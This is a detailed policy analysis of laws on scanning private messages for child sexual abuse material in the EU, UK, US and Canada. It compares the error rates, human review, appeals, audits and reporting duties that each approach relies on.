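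The extension that Parliament rejected in March came back in July because a second vote follows different rules. The Council sent Parliament its own text, which MEPs could reject or amend only with an absolute majority of 360 votes, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). On 9 July, 314 MEPs voted to reject the text and 276 to keep it. More MEPs opposed it than in March, but they were 46 votes short. MEPs then amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. A final attempt to reject the amended version failed by 276 votes to 286, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

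Rudl, a journalist at netzpolitik.org, calls this a political manoeuvre by the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). But the 360-vote rule is a normal part of EU lawmaking. The last vote also suggests that slightly more MEPs preferred the amended exception to none. The Council accepted the amendment, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028.

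### What the 2026 regulation allows

The regulation lets messaging and email providers look for known and new abuse images and for grooming. It excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out client-side scanning, which checks a message before the phone encrypts it.

The final text published by the Council of the EU requires a person to confirm a new image or a suspected case of grooming before the provider reports it. For matches with known images, it requires only human oversight and, "where necessary", human intervention, so the provider can report a match that nobody has viewed.

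Tools that scan text may detect patterns that point to abuse, but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". Grooming detectors must rely on objective risk factors, such as a difference in age and the likely involvement of a child. A tool that uses only ages and how often someone contacts strangers could comply, but a language model that scores whole conversations probably could not, because its accuracy comes from processing what people mean.

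The regulation sets no maximum error rate. It requires providers to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible", but no provider can follow this literally, because the surest way to avoid false positives is to raise the threshold until the tool flags nothing. Regulators will have to decide how much recall a provider may lose to reduce false positives.

Providers must publish how much data they process and how many false positives each technology produces, using a standard form that the Commission had about three months to design. The old exception also required error figures, but companies supplied ratios that nobody could compare. If the new form defines false positives consistently and includes flags that reviewers later remove, outsiders could calculate false positive rates for real traffic. The first new reports are due around the end of January 2027.

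Providers must also assess the effect on privacy and consult a data protection authority before they use a tool. Those already scanning that had not completed the consultation have until about March 2027 to complete it, if they began consulting within a month of the regulation taking effect. Providers may keep data about a suspected case for at most 12 months and must tell users whose accounts they block how to complain or go to court. The Commission has 18 months to report on whether the exception is proportionate. That is about two months before the exception expires, which leaves little time for the findings to influence what replaces it.

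### Competing plans for a permanent EU law

The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. Its main instrument was the detection order, which would compel a particular service to scan its users' content. The Commission, Parliament and Council have since taken very different positions.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2026 talks | Council, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can authorities compel scanning? | Yes | Yes | No |
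| Whose messages? | Everyone's on a service that receives an order | Suspects' | Everyone's, if the company chooses |
| What may the software look for? | Known images, new images, grooming | Known images | Governments disagree |
| Who approves it? | A court or independent authority | A judge | No judge |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | Excluded |

The Parliament would require companies to scan, but only suspects' communications, while the Council would let companies scan everyone's communications voluntarily. In its 2023 position, the Parliament also wanted detection orders to be temporary and used only as a last resort.

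The base-rate argument favours the Parliament's plan, but searching only suspects would probably find fewer offenders. The Council insists that detections should not fall below the current level under voluntary scanning, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026) reports that governments also doubt the orders would add much, since police can already demand a suspect's data from a provider and search it themselves. That objection is reasonable if police want stored messages, but it also means the dispute is mostly about people nobody yet suspects.

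The Council's lawyers, who criticised the 2022 proposal, also object to the compromise texts of 2026. They see no problem with voluntary scanning of public content, but they regard the plan for private messages as another general search of people's communications and think that making it voluntary does not fix the legal problem. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court.

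### Where the talks stand

The three institutions have been negotiating the permanent law in meetings called trilogues since December 2025. By late May 2026 they had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. At the sixth political trilogue, on 29 September, they settled the tasks of a new EU centre against child sexual abuse but not the rules for private messages.

Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had proposed that companies scan under "search plans". Each plan would apparently set out the company's technology and its protection against errors. The scanning could cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. Scanning part of a service could still include a very large number of innocent people, so a search plan is not necessarily targeted. Germany's negotiators did not understand what the term meant and opposed the plans before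 the meeting.

A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November shows that EU governments disagree about voluntary scanning. At least nine want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. France and Hungary treat the inclusion of grooming as a red line. Meister lists Italy, Poland and Austria among the governments critical of any scanning by providers.

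The cable also reports that the Irish presidency was considering talks with the leaders of the Parliament's political groups, because it found most of the Parliament's negotiators too rigid. They had refused to support compromises that the lead negotiator, the Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, had reached. Ireland denied contacting the group leaders.

The exclusion of encrypted messages is now less certain to last than it was in the summer. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked Irish proposal that, according to the German Bar Association, would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warns that this could allow companies to scan on users' devices. The proposal would not require this, but it would remove the temporary regulation's clear prohibition.

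National ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Council's negotiating mandate, and the next trilogue is due on 8 December. One option is to combine permanent voluntary scanning with detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group, calls this a "ridiculous" compromise because the Parliament wanted targeted measures to replace mass scanning. If the talks fail, the temporary regulation stays in force until April 2028.

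### The scientists' and child protection groups' arguments

The day before the ambassadors met, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urge the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. In an earlier letter, quoted in Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*, more than 500 scientists objected in September 2025 that no machine-learning algorithm can detect unknown abuse images "without committing a large number of errors", and that scanning on a device "inherently undermines" the protection that end-to-end encryption should provide.

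The first objection is a good reason to restrict scanning to known images, but not a reason to reject exact hash matching. The second would be mostly irrelevant if the law keeps excluding encrypted messages, but would matter again if Ireland's proposal passes. Neither objection settles whether companies may match known images in unencrypted messages. The case against such matching depends more on whether scanning everyone is proportionate than on how often the software is wrong.

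Child protection groups want the permission to be permanent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and supplies hashes to companies, argues that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. A coalition quoted by Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, wants voluntary detection to cover every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. Their strongest reason for going beyond known images is that matching against a hash list cannot identify a child whose abuse nobody has yet discovered. Detecting grooming could also stop some abuse before it starts.

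Officials make a similar case from police work. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern about investigations when the exception was about to lapse. According to a Commission statement reproduced in *La Comisión acoge acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, providers' reports start up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse. If that figure is even roughly right, losing all the reports would greatly damage investigations, but it is a maximum and includes reports from social media and file storage, which the exception does not govern.

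Spain's representative pointed out in the November talks that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The finding shows a serious failure by TikTok, but it only weakly supports scanning private messages if the campaigners could see the videos. The negotiators disagree much less about searching public content.

### Britain's accredited technology

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further than any law now in force in the EU. It lets Ofcom order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse content, including in private messages, and it does not exempt encrypted services. The power covers terrorism content only when that content is public. Ofcom can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop or obtain a suitable tool.

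Before issuing an order, Ofcom must obtain a report from an independent expert, warn the company and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. It must consider, among other things, how common the content is on the service and how the order would affect privacy and free expression. Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice cannot recommend software that scans private messages, so these orders are the main way to compel companies to scan them under the act.

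The tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy that a government minister approves on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom consulted on these standards from December 2024 to March 2025. It proposed either an audit of how the developer had built and tested the tool, or the same audit plus independent performance tests. An audit alone can confirm that a developer followed sensible procedures without establishing how often the tool is wrong. Even a tool that passes an independent test could produce mostly false flags on a service where abuse is rare.

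Ofcom cannot order a service to use accredited technology until the minister has approved a standard and a tool has met it. During the bill's final stages in 2023, the government said that Ofcom would use the power only where it was technically feasible. That reassured some encrypted services, but the condition does not appear in the act, and a later government could judge feasibility differently.

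### What US law requires and permits

The federal law that requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material also states that they need not monitor users or search for it. A company can therefore avoid filing most reports by choosing not to search, or by encrypting messages so that it cannot search them.

The law does not require a company that scans to report every uncertain image, but it gives the company good reasons to do so. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law also protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports, with exceptions for conduct such as malice or recklessness. There is no comparable fine for reporting an innocent parent, so the penalties make a miss more expensive for the company than a false positive.

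The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of users' messages, including threats of violence. An exception allows, but does not require, providers to give the authorities messages relating to an emergency if they believe in good faith that the emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury and requires disclosure without delay.

Good faith is a lenient standard, because a company can meet it and still be wrong. How the act applies to chatbots is also uncertain. Congress wrote it for companies that carry or store messages between other people. A chatbot company is arguably a party to the conversation, so it might be free to share it without an emergency. If so, the company's own privacy policy may restrict it more than the act does.

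The act requires the attorney general to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received contents from through emergency disclosures. The report must also summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases that the department closed without criminal charges. These cases are relevant to false positives but are not necessarily mistakes, since police may prevent an attack without charging anyone. The report also leaves out disclosures made directly to local police. Still, it shows that a government can track what follows a referral without publishing anyone's messages.

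### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canada's federal privacy act for businesses allows a company to report a dangerous user without the user's consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then inform the user in writing without delay, a safeguard that the American exception lacks. A separate 2011 law requires internet services to report child abuse material they learn of, but does not require them to search for it.

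After the shooting, the justice minister threatened new legislation. Since then, the debate has been about whether reporting violent users, which is now permitted, should be required.

Such a duty would be harder to write than one for abuse images, because it would depend on predicting what a user will do. Public anger already gives companies a reason to over-report, and a law that punished them for missed attacks but protected them when they reported harmless users would add to it. A narrow duty could cover only specific threats against an identifiable person. However, OpenAI dropped its requirement for a target, means and time because some attackers never mention them, and a narrow law would miss the same people.

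### Police risk scores under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some police uses of software to judge people. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime based on objective, verifiable facts.

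A chatbot company that flags a user for describing a plan to kill a former partner would probably fall outside the ban, because the flag is based on what the user wrote about a particular crime. A system that gave every user a danger score based on age, mood and habits would come much closer to the banned practice. The NSA's scoring of Pakistani phone users resembles that practice, but the act exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

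Other police tools count as high-risk, including those that use more than profiling to assess a person's risk of offending and those that evaluate the reliability of evidence. Developers must test these tools for accuracy and design them so that a person can oversee them. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of them. The act was originally due to apply these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

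The high-risk category covers systems used by police or on their behalf. A system that a company uses to scan messages and enforce its own rules is therefore largely outside the category, even if its flags end up in police files.

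## Proposed safeguards and how they fare against the evidence

The laws and court rulings described so far rely heavily on safeguards such as human review, audits and complaints procedures, which deal with different mistakes. A company's reviewer can stop a wrong report from reaching the police, but cannot undo the scan or help someone they have misjudged.

| Safeguard | Who wants it | What it should reduce | Evidence that it works |
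|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning only suspects | European Parliament | Innocent people screened | Good on false flags, poor on what police would lose |
| Known images only | European Parliament, many researchers | Wrong flags | Good, from laboratory tests and live traffic |
| Validation plan for new material | Wilde | Tools of unknown accuracy | Untried |
| Human review | EU law, most companies | Wrong reports | Removes many false flags, with unmeasured mistakes of its own |
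| Appeal and compensation | National Research Council | Lasting harm to innocent people | Appeals correct some errors; compensation is untried |
| Standard error reports | EU law | Errors that outsiders cannot see | No company used the first form |
| Independent audits | National Research Council | Untested claims, misuse by staff | Few examples |
| Published criteria and totals | Geist | Arbitrary referrals to police | Too early to tell |

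### Scanning only suspects

Only the first of these safeguards greatly reduces the number of innocent people whose messages the software checks. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a billion messages, police suspects send 20,000 of them, including 200 of the 1,000 targets. If the same tool scanned only the suspects' messages, it would find 180 targets and wrongly flag about 20 innocent messages, so nine in ten flags would be correct. Scanning everyone would find 900 targets and wrongly flag about a million messages. Limiting the scan to suspects therefore avoids roughly 1,400 false flags for each target that only the wider scan would find.

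Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many of the 720 lost targets the police would find in other ways. Levy and Robinson explain that a company's report may start a new investigation, add evidence against an existing suspect, or show that someone already being prosecuted did more than the police knew. Britain did not have the data in 2022 to distinguish these cases. Targeting loses little if most reports concern people the police already suspect, but a great deal if most concern strangers.

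The German foreign intelligence service found more relevant terrorism messages after it stopped searching for words and used only known addresses. That is encouraging, but it may not apply to child grooming. Terrorists often contact each other, so one suspect can lead to the next, whereas a man who grooms children on his own may have no link to any suspect.

Most plans for targeted scanning also require a judge's approval. The National Research Council recommended outside authorisation, typically from a court, for government programs that use sensitive or secretly collected personal data. It also acknowledged that American courts rarely refuse surveillance requests. Officials say they prepare better requests because they have to persuade a judge, but refusals would be just as rare if judges approved almost anything. The share of approved searches that found what the police were looking for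 would be a better test.

A judge must also decide how much an order covers. The National Research Council notes, for example, that when criminals keep replacing their phones, an order for one number is much less useful than an order for every phone a person uses. Online accounts raise the same problem, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account shows. But an order for all of a suspect's accounts requires someone to identify them, and a wrong guess exposes a stranger's messages.

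### Limiting scanning to known images

Restricting software to known images avoids the much higher error rates of classifiers, but how much it misses depends on the kind of online child abuse. Levy and Robinson distinguish seven kinds of behaviour, and matching images against a list mainly suits two: offenders trading pictures, and people passing on a shocking picture in disgust or as a bad joke. It does little against live-streamed abuse, offenders planning together, or teenagers sending each other new pictures of themselves.

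Many of the reports that NCMEC receives seem to be about people who share child abuse images out of disgust and usually have no sexual interest in children. A law that limited scanning to known images would produce accurate flags, but many would be about people whom the police have little reason to pursue. Removing the images would still help the victims shown in them.

Such a law might catch more grooming than its critics expect. Offenders often send children existing abuse pictures to win their trust and persuade them to send their own, and hash matching can detect the existing pictures without scanning the text of the conversation. There is no published figure for how often offenders do this, so it is hard to say how much grooming would still go undetected.

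Software could also look for grooming in account data alone, such as how often an adult contacts children who do not reply. This protects the content of messages, but Levy and Robinson object that the police would be told only that software had flagged someone, without explanation or evidence. They doubt that such a tip could justify surveillance or an arrest. A flag might be enough to justify closing an account that is used like a spammer's, or warning a child.

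### Accuracy standards and Wilde's two-part law

The European Commission's 2022 proposal would require scanning tools to be "sufficiently reliable", meaning that they limit errors "to the maximum extent possible". Wilde points out that this sentence applies equally to known images, new images and grooming. Other conditions become stricter as the search becomes more intrusive. For example, an order to look for grooming would expire sooner than one to look for known images. None of the conditions depends on whether anyone can establish the tool's error rate.

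A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken such a rule, because "errors" covers both misses and false flags. A company could defend either the high or the middle threshold in the earlier table as the best it could do. The European Commission notes that providers can adjust their tools to the balance they consider appropriate.

A fixed limit on the false positive rate would be easier to enforce, but the same rate can produce mostly correct flags on one service and mostly false ones on another. The National Research Council proposed judging whether the rate is acceptable by the purpose of the search, how badly a flag affects a person and how likely further investigation is. This standard is also vague, but a regulator could turn it into separate limits for separate responses. It might allow one innocent person among every 20 reported to the police, and a much higher share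 of innocent people among those who only see a warning on their own screen.

Wilde would set separate rules for known and new material. The rules for known material would stay close to those in the proposal, but would also require regular published measurements from live traffic. For new material, the authorities could order scanning only after someone had registered a credible plan for testing it. The plan would not have to contain results, but it would have to state how the testers will establish which unseen images really show abuse, who will do this, what they will compare the results with, and when.

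Wilde cites the precedent of lie detectors, another contested technology. In 2003 the US National Academies concluded that supporters could not show that the tests did no net harm, because nobody had worked out how to validate them.

Registering a plan in advance would also stop a company from picking whichever definition of an error produced the best figure. But a company could register a good plan, get poor results and keep scanning, unless the order ended when the results failed to meet a limit set in the plan. The proposal concerns compulsory orders, while companies in the EU now scan voluntarily. They must already consult a data protection authority about their tools, and the authority could ask for a testing plan then.

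### Human review

Human reviewers reject most of the software's flags in European passenger screening and at Gaggle, but that does not show how often the reviewers are right. School staff in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts that Gaggle's reviewers had passed on.

If the first review is weak, the work falls to people who have less time for it. Wilde reports that 13 prosecutors handle child abuse material at North Rhine-Westphalia's central cybercrime unit. In 2025 they completed about 14,800 investigations, or roughly five each per working day. A prosecutor must also read every case involving a hijacked account before dropping it.

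Human review also intrudes on privacy. In the example of a billion messages, reviewers open about a million innocent ones to forward 855 targets. Seeing more context helps them make fewer mistakes, but it also exposes more of innocent people's lives. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation, and the company tries to limit the intrusion with secure systems, confidentiality rules and restrictions on what each reviewer can access. More context does not guarantee the right answer, as Google's review of Mark's family photos showed.

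Reviewers may also trust the software too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Those with a mostly reliable computer aid missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

An experiment with doctors is closer to the work of judging flagged pictures. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

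These numbers do not carry over directly to content reviewers, who do different work. The direction of the bias may also depend on the tool's precision. About 199 in 200 hash matches are correct, so a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and may accept a false match. When nearly all flags are false, as with a grooming classifier, the reviewer is more likely to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real case.

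Companies can measure both mistakes by secretly adding items with a known answer to the reviewers' queue. The National Research Council recommends such blind tests. Google and Yubo told the European Commission that they check the quality of their reviewers' decisions, but the Commission's report does not include the results. Publishing them would be one of the cheapest improvements available and would show whether a review stage deserves the trust that courts and legislatures place in it.

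### Notice, appeal and compensation

The National Research Council wanted counterterrorism programs to offer redress to innocent people they harm. Redress could range from an apology to money, but should at least include an explicit acknowledgement of the harm and a correction that makes a repeat less likely. Whoever holds a record, including a private company, should have the duty to correct it. Google gave Mark neither an acknowledgement nor a correction after the police had cleared him. A rule requiring someone who did not make the first decision to review the case after police clear a user would have given him a much better chance of a correction.

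Appeals already correct some mistakes, as the companies' complaint figures show, but people can appeal only if they know what happened to them. Scheffler and Mayer found that research on screening encrypted messages largely neglects notice and appeal. Some designs report a match to the company but have no way to tell the user. If a scanner blocks an innocent message and a reviewer clears it on appeal, the phone needs a way to recognise the message as approved, but a list of approved messages creates its own privacy problems.

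Telling people they have been flagged can also warn offenders, so notice sometimes has to wait until an investigation is over. The National Research Council considered whether terrorists might use a complaints procedure to learn how to avoid detection, and concluded that a sound program should not be so easy to defeat. The risk is even smaller when a messaging account has been closed, because the offender already knows that something went wrong.

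Compensation could also make companies more careful. US law penalises a large provider that wilfully fails to report abuse material, but not one that reports an innocent person in good faith. At an error rate of one in a thousand, Google would have wrongly banned 270 users in 2021. Paying each of them $1,000 would have cost $270,000, which is less than a third of the maximum fine for a first failure to report and too little to influence a company of Google's size. Paying each $100,000 would have cost $27 million, which might have made better reviewers worth paying for.

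American companies do not have to scan. If compensating people for wrong reports became expensive, some companies would probably stop looking for abuse material, or fight complaints harder to avoid admitting a mistake. A modest fixed payment, owed only when a company fails to correct an error within, say, a month, would reduce that risk because the company could avoid paying by handling appeals well. No scanning program has tried compensation, so nobody knows how companies would respond.

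### A common error report

The EU required companies to publish error figures starting in February 2022, but the European Commission did not adopt a standard form for reporting them until 25 November 2024. None of the five companies used the form for 2023 or 2024. They told the Commission that it had arrived only towards the end of the reporting period.

For 2023 that excuse is valid, because those reports were due ten months before the form existed. For 2024 the companies had about two months, enough to fill in a form but not to reconstruct counts they had never kept. They could still have given separate figures for each technology, as the law required, but they combined them.

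The 2026 regulation could have the same problem. If the Commission took the full three months it had to design the new form, companies saw it in about October, with their first reports due in January. The first comparable year may therefore be 2027.

A useful report would track flags from the scan to the police and cover each tool separately. All the figures in this model are invented.

| Entry for one year | Known images | New images |
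|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Flags before any review | 27,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags that reviewers rejected | 150 | 15,000 |
| Reports sent | 26,850 | 5,000 |
| Test targets the software caught | 950 of 1,000 | 120 of 200 |
| Innocent test items that reviewers wrongly upheld | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Accounts closed | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Accounts restored after a complaint | 120 | 200 |
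| Reports with a known police outcome | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, no crime or wrong person | 1,500 | 500 |

Dividing the rejected flags by the items scanned gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 67 million for known images and 1 in 67,000 for new ones. The second rate is about a thousand times higher, which a combined figure for the two tools would not show.

The reviewers in this example wrongly uphold 5% of innocent items, whichever tool flagged them. For known images, the 150 rejections imply about 158 false flags, of which eight became reports. For new images, the 15,000 rejections imply about 15,800 false flags, of which about 790 became reports, or 16% of the 5,000 reports. Nobody could tell from the company's own count of rejected flags that the same error rate is harmless for known images but serious for new ones.

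The police figures are higher because they also include hijacked accounts and pictures that are legal in the country concerned. Counting "no crime" and "wrong person" separately would be better still, since the first may reflect differences between countries' laws, while the second means an innocent person came under suspicion.

Companies may object that publishing recall helps offenders choose a service. That is a fair concern for a tool that catches little, and a regulator could receive those two entries in confidence. The objection hardly applies to false-positive figures, which don't help anyone avoid detection.

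### Audits, logs and secret lists

Published figures are only as good as the counting behind them. The National Research Council drew up a long checklist for government programs that use personal data, built around two questions: does the program work, and is it consistent with the law and the country's values? Several of its points bear directly on false positives:

- Somebody other than the agency or the seller must test the program, under realistic conditions and on enough data.
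- Officials must show that the rate of false positives is acceptable, and state what will happen to the people flagged.
- A named person or office must be responsible for finding and correcting errors.
- The program must keep a permanent record, protected against tampering, of who looked at which data.
- An independent party must audit the program at least once a year, and the agency must report to Congress just as often.

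Most of the systems described so far would fail at least one of these safeguards. The NSA trained and tested SKYNET on examples from the same seven couriers, and Lawrence's schools had no audit of whether Gaggle worked.

The checklist is sensible, but there is almost no evidence of how it performs in practice. The National Research Council knew of no evaluation of this kind for any data mining or deception detection program then in use. It also admitted that earlier panels had given the government much the same advice, which had largely not been followed. Because agencies may ignore the checklist, its value depends on whether a law makes a program's funding or legal authority conditional on passing it.

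The committee also advised developers to test new tools on artificial data, then at a few sites, before using them widely. A small trial would suit message scanning well, since a company could begin with 1% of its users and stop if there were too many false flags. Artificial data is less helpful, since the errors come from medical photos, private jokes and other borderline material that developers may not think to invent.

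The committee proposed to "mine the miners and track the trackers" by searching access records for staff misuse with the same tools that analysts use on everyone else. It suggested that this might have exposed Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, sooner. Such records allowed overseers to count improper FBI searches of Section 702 data, but they do not cover the searches that the FBI failed to track.

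Secret hash lists are harder to audit, but publishing them would help offenders evade detection. A partial solution is for the keeper of a list to publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, which reveals nothing useful about the entries. Phones and companies can then confirm that they all have the same version, so a government cannot secretly add a protest poster to the list in one country alone. Levy and Robinson's plan adds private audits of the contents.

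The fingerprint proves that the list is the same everywhere, but it doesn't show whether every entry belongs on it. To check that, an auditor must look at the pictures behind NCMEC's nine million hashes. If an auditor checked 3,000 random entries and found no mistakes, up to one in a thousand entries on the full list, or 9,000, could still be wrong. If someone had planted ten entries, the same check would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of finding any of them. Requiring child protection groups in several countries to approve each entry would protect better against planting, because a government would have to influence all of them.

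An auditor could also run the missing test described earlier, checking innocent photos against the real list and receiving only the number of matches. For encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer suggest methods that add up statistics from many phones without revealing any one person's data. The public could then check claims about a tool's false positive rate. As with Microsoft's figures, the number of flags alone would give an upper limit on that rate, but someone would still have to review the flags to find out how many were wrong.

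### Disclosure by chatbot companies

Chatbot companies face none of the EU's reporting duties when they refer a user for planned violence, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. Geist wants the law to make companies publish their criteria and totals, and argues that the public should judge each company by its procedures and whether it followed them. That is fairer than judging a company by whether a particular user later killed someone, which it could not have known. But the test works only if the criteria are precise enough for a reviewer to tell when a company has broken them. OpenAI's standard of "an imminent and credible risk" leaves so much to judgement that a reviewer could defend almost any decision.

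Anonymised examples would help, particularly pairs of similar cases in which the company referred one user but not the other. OpenAI has promised some examples in its new Community Safety Report, the first edition of which will cover July to December 2026, according to Rijo. The report should explain, with "relevant data", how OpenAI detects and responds to violence, how well its safeguards work and what it has changed. OpenAI has not listed the figures it will include or committed to a breakdown of referrals by country, and it will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful".

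OpenAI's reports on government requests for user data show that it can publish more than a total. For the second half of 2025, it reported how many requests it received, how many it granted and how many accounts were affected. It received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Altogether, it disclosed data on at most 392 accounts. Its own referrals to the police would reach about 400 in half a year at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, but it has published no comparable breakdown for them. A similar table could show how many cases staff investigated, how many they referred, how many came from each country and how many the police closed without action.

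It also matters whether a company counts reports or people. OpenAI says its reports to NCMEC can include several about the same user or file, as well as additions to earlier reports. If it counted violence referrals the same way, 200 referrals could concern far fewer than 200 people.

The outcome of a report is the hardest information to obtain, because the police have it, not the company. Levy and Robinson report that Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 child abuse reports from NCMEC in 2021 and passed 20,038 to local forces. That year, police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and protected more than 8,700 children. These totals suggest that the reports were useful, but nobody could link individual reports to convictions.

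A reference number on each report would solve much of this. When the police closed a case, they could return one of a few standard answers, such as "wrong person", "no crime", "already a suspect" or "new suspect". These answers would also show how much targeted scanning would miss and which accounts the company should restore. Police forces with a backlog could follow up a random sample. If they traced 200 reports and found that 20% concerned innocent people, the true share would probably lie between 14% and 26%. OpenAI makes so few referrals over violence that the police could trace every one.
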